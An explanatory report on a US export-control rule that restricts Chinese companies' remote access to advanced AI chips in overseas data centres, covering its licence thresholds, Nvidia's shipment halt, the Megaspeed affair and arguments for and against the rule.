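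The first depends on who will use the computing power. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it. As elsewhere in the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

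The second depends on where the chips are going. A seller needs a licence to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese clients. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

This second requirement does not apply to chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the shipments are reported. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exempt companies file monthly reports, but the law firm Morrison Foerster says in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the seller must file them.

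Several summaries mix up the two requirements. The summary line of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) places the restricted data centres in arms-embargoed nations, but the first requirement is aimed at data centres that are usually elsewhere. The blogger Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a rule on data centres in Malaysia and four other countries and omits the worldwide part.

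Japan is not one of the five countries, although Nvidia had reportedly increased its checks there and prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan describe schemes that used Japanese companies. A Japanese neocloud without a Chinese parent can still buy chips without a licence unless it will rent too many of them to Chinese companies.

BIS also used the rule to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce it, and to confirm that sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China need a licence. The new rule also gave chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not restricted when its designer is in a country subject to a licence requirement. This partly closes the gap that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, complained about in May.

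### How many chips reach the threshold?

Nvidia's B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8, or about 36,000:

*12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3*

A data centre can therefore rent at most 333 B200s to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold. Because the chips usually come in servers of eight, the practical limit is 41 servers. The limit for the older H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, is roughly 760 chips.

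This is a small amount of computing power for a modern data centre. At 14 kilowatts each, 42 B200 servers would need about 0.6 megawatts, while Aolani alone had committed to about 80 megawatts of capacity for 2026. The cluster of 36,000 Blackwell chips that Aolani reportedly planned for ByteDance would have a TPP of about 1.3 billion if all the chips were B200s, which is 108 times the threshold. A job that kept the whole cluster busy for a day would take 333 chips at least 108 days.

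The following examples assume that the buyer has no Chinese parent, since it would otherwise need a licence anyway.

| Buyer of B200 servers | Its clients | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese neocloud | A Chinese company renting 300 chips | No |
| Japanese neocloud | A Chinese company renting 1,000 chips | Yes, because of the client |
| Malaysian neocloud | Malaysian companies only | Yes, because of the destination |
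| American company with a data centre in Malaysia | American companies only | No, with monthly reports |
| American company with a data centre in Malaysia | A Chinese company renting 1,000 chips | Yes, because of the client |

The last row matters to Oracle, which had reportedly agreed in October to supply Tencent with about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia. Being American does not exempt Oracle from the first requirement.

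A Chinese company could try to stay under the threshold by spreading its rentals across data centres. If it rented 300 B200s at each of 20 Japanese sites, it would have 6,000 chips, or 18 times the threshold, without exceeding it at any one site. BIS anticipated this and counts "linked data centers" as one. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole.

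Sites without such links would be of limited use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. They would be better suited to running a finished model, because a few chips can answer each request. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises an article by the chip research firm of that name, suggests that Chinese developers may therefore start training their models at home and running them abroad. This would reverse the reported pattern of 2025, when Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia and could run them in China.

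It is less clear how the limit applies to a data centre with several small Chinese clients. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 50 B200s, for 500 chips in total. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to what a data centre supplies to Chinese "companies", which suggests counting all 500 chips together. The law firm Wiley Rein refers to what the data centre supplies to "an entity" (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)), which would leave each client far below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the counting method in their comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

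The rule also has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception could be valuable to ByteDance, whose main product is a video feed. But a client could use the same chips to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next, and the data centre's operator would have to know which the client was doing.

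### What changes for data centres that already rent to Chinese companies?

Until November, BIS had told companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. Wiley Rein traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A chip in Johor does not cross a border when an engineer in Shenzhen uses it, so BIS did not count this as an export.

BIS has not fully abandoned that view. It regulates the chip based on how it will be used, rather than regulating the rental itself. The seller has to consider who the data centre's clients will be before a sale, and the data centre takes over that duty afterwards. Suppose a neocloud in Osaka buys 2,000 B200s for Japanese clients, loses a client, and wants to rent 500 of the chips to a company from Shenzhen instead. The neocloud would need a licence for the change, even though it is not American and even if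 it bought the chips secondhand.

The neocloud also cannot argue that its servers are foreign products with only a few American parts. That argument works for many goods under the regulations, but Morrison Foerster notes that it is not available here.

Data centres that were already above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) says that cloud companies have 90 days to *apply*, but BIS's wording is that they must "obtain" the licence in that time. An operator that applied in the last week would therefore need a very quick decision to meet the deadline.

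The Tokyo company Datasection would be among those affected if its main customer is Tencent, as reported. Serving Tencent through an intermediary would not exempt it, because the rule covers "direct or indirect access".

BIS will consider applications case by case. Its policy is stricter on selling the same chips to a Chinese-owned company, where it presumes that it will refuse. In principle, a Chinese company could therefore get permission to rent chips that its own subsidiary could not buy.

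The rule also affects how people may judge past rentals. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already given Chinese companies remote access. A neocloud accused over such a rental could cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, but they would be a weaker defence if the neocloud had known that its client was training models for military intelligence, which BIS had warned about in May 2025.

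### Why November?

The government was preparing the rule well before Nvidia's leadership crisis. On 31 August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that controls might extend from chip shipments to the remote use of chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said officials might share a draft with the industry as soon as September, and called it a "cut-down" version of the AI Diffusion Rule. That description fits the five-country requirement, since the Diffusion Rule would have covered many more countries.

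On 8 November, Nvidia began investigating Huang, who had admitted to an affair with a senior executive at Megaspeed. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that US officials suspect her of being a Chinese spy, which Huang disputes. He resigned four days after the investigation opened, and BIS announced the rule the following Monday.

Huang had been the industry's most prominent opponent of tighter controls. On 12 November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) predicted in the SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that restrictions on China would now increase much faster. The rule seemed to confirm this within days, but nobody could have written it in that time. The crisis may have determined when the government published the rule, and perhaps made it harder to argue for delay. If Huang's absence had been the main cause,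 the government might have softened the rule when he returned, but it stayed in force after Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board, citing input from the US government, said Huang's return posed no risk to national security.

#### Who wrote the rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the National Security Council, which advises the president, and the Treasury Department wrote the rule and directed the work on it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

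This is hard to reconcile with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, in which two people familiar with the process said the Commerce Department was finishing the rule. The department may have prepared a draft that the White House took over, or BIS may have only finished what others had written. BIS's wording could mean that it disagreed with the result, or that the White House wanted the credit.

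Officials outside the Commerce Department also had a reason to take charge, because the department was facing criticism over its handling of chip exports, including the Megaspeed inquiry. Grunewald writes that Nvidia's top lawyer had contacted the department's investigators to ask about Singapore's detention of the Megaspeed executive. No public evidence shows that this is why the Treasury and the National Security Council became involved.

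#### Huang's testimony

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed AI chips were being smuggled, as PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). According to Grunewald, he had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. After his testimony, Nvidia could no longer argue against enforcement by saying there was no problem to solve, though it could still argue that a particular rule was badly designed.

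Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and apologised for falling short of the company's own standards of conduct. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

That statement is significant because the Justice Department is leading the Megaspeed investigation and has seen evidence that the public has not. But the statement is not a final finding, because the investigation was still open. Five days later, prosecutors brought new charges that mentioned Megaspeed but did not name Huang or Nvidia as defendants. Members of Congress said they would continue their own inquiry.

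### The halt in server shipments

Nvidia stopped its partners from shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia a week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported on 26 November, citing three people familiar with the matter. Nvidia declined to comment, and Dell and Supermicro did not immediately respond, according to *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026).

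The halt mostly follows from the law. From 19 November, nobody could send a restricted chip to a Malaysian neocloud without a licence, and few if any sellers could have obtained one in a week. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, treats the halt as a sign that Nvidia knows how risky these shipments are. That may be right, but Nvidia would have had to stop most of these shipments even if it trusted every buyer. The rule makes a conditional exception for shipments already on their way, which can arrive until 21 December.

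Nvidia may have halted more shipments than it had to. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), an AFP story, describes a halt for "buyers" in the four countries. If these buyers included American companies, Nvidia was holding back servers it could still lawfully supply. A pause of a few weeks might make sense while Nvidia worked out how to do the reporting.

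Brazil needs licences too but was not on the list of halted countries, most likely because the Financial Times' sources were talking about Asia or because Nvidia had few Brazilian orders to stop. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia and its partners were still assessing how to meet the new requirements, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026).

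#### Stalled loans and missing instructions

Within days, banks suspended about $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance, reportedly Aolani's. Aolani had to pay for its servers before it could rent them out. It now needed one licence to receive them in Malaysia and might need another to let ByteDance use them. If BIS refused either, the banks would have lent money for a data centre with no chips or no main client.

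SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in about the first two weeks after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The delayed business may still go ahead once BIS starts to issue licences.

Buyers also complained about a lack of guidance. One executive told the Financial Times that there was none on how to apply. BIS already has a website for licence applications, so the executive probably meant that nobody knew what applicants had to prove. A server maker can describe a shipment, but a neocloud in Johor that has never dealt with BIS would have to show who its clients are, who owns them, how much computing power each will use and perhaps what for. Neoclouds that already had large Chinese clients had to do this by February.

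### Arguments for and against the rule

BIS calls the restriction on renting a "logical extension" of its existing controls. A Chinese company could not buy 10,000 Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same number from a data centre next door and train the same model. Whether the company owns or rents the chips makes little difference to the danger BIS is worried about, which is that such models could help China's military and intelligence services, for example in developing weapons or planning cyberattacks.

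Grunewald's estimate supports the decision to cover renting as well as smuggling. He calculates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI, using a different method, gave a median estimate that smuggled chips alone made up roughly a third of the total at the end of 2025. Even if enforcement had stopped all smuggling, China would therefore still have had a large source of computing power in rented chips.

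Customs records provide the best evidence for the five-country requirement. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records sending to China. Much of this gap has an innocent explanation. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so an ordinary server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China.

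The prices are more suspicious, because servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues put the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They also say restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China, but that figure comes from a private model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it.

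The same article gives a reason to doubt that BIS chose the right places. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source of smuggled chips is the United States, from which traders re-export them. They also point out that Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new rule does not obviously stop this, because BIS controls exports and transfers within other countries, and moving a server from a factory in California to a data centre in Texas is neither.

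Parekh objects to the rule's premise, arguing that the Malaysian data centres serving Chinese companies were mostly part of a system that the US government chose, "and for good reasons". Huang made a related argument for years, that the United States benefits when Chinese developers depend on American technology. Renting has the added advantage that the chips stay in a country where American officials can ask to see them, and Washington can cut off access later, as it now has.

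But after its lease in Johor ends, ByteDance still owns any model it trained there. The argument for allowing rentals is therefore stronger when a Chinese company uses the chips to run a model than when it uses them to train one. BIS's limit on the size of each site partly reflects that difference, since small rentals are more useful for running models than for training them.

Patel and colleagues support some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests and that politicians are not thinking through the consequences. One such consequence would be more smuggling. A company that loses 5,000 rented chips in Malaysia may try to buy some on the black market in Shenzhen, where prices were already about five times the American level. Nobody yet knows how many companies will do this, how many will switch to Chinese chips, and how many will get a licence.

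#### A rule or a law

Congress may pass a law restricting chip rentals. The proposed Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would let the Commerce Department control remote access directly, without having to regulate the sale of the chip. Patel and colleagues wrote on 12 November that RASA or similar legislation had passed the House and was likely to move forward. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming measures.

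The bill would add little to the new rule in the short term, but it could cover cases that the rule does not, such as data centres in the United States. A law would also be harder to undo. This administration had already dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and, as part of a truce with China, suspended its own Affiliates Rule. BIS could also drop the November rule if trade talks required it.

### Does the rule replace the white list?

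BIS now makes some of the decisions that Nvidia used to make alone. A Malaysian neocloud previously needed only Nvidia's approval and a server maker willing to sell. Since November it has also needed a licence from BIS, and if BIS refuses, the company cannot buy the chips even if it is on Nvidia's white list.

Nvidia's checks are still necessary under the rule. BIS requires chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Nvidia or its server makers would have to collect much the same information as before, to decide which sales need a licence and to support the applications. They also have no reason to apply for a customer they don't trust. In the five countries, a list of approved customers could therefore serve as a first filter before BIS makes its decision.

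Nvidia's judgement matters more in Japan and India, where a neocloud with no Chinese parent and no large Chinese clients can buy chips without a licence, often without any government review before the sale. If the new licences drive smugglers out of Malaysia and Singapore, Nvidia would have to catch them with its own checks in places like these.

One of Nvidia's conditions is now clearly too weak. Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies to keep Chinese clients below half of their business. A neocloud with 10,000 B200s could do that and still rent 4,900 of them to a Chinese company, almost 15 times the number that now requires a licence. For a neocloud with 600 chips, Nvidia's condition would be stricter than the licence rule, because 49% of 600 is only 294.

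Nvidia recently demanded tracking software and customer lists, which suggests that it is adding to its checks. By early December, nobody had reported that Nvidia had dropped the white list, or that BIS would consider whether a customer was on it.

The rule could also make the government's approval scheme, the validated end-user programme, more attractive. If BIS accepts applications from the five countries, a neocloud could now gain more from being on the government's public list than from being on Nvidia's private list.
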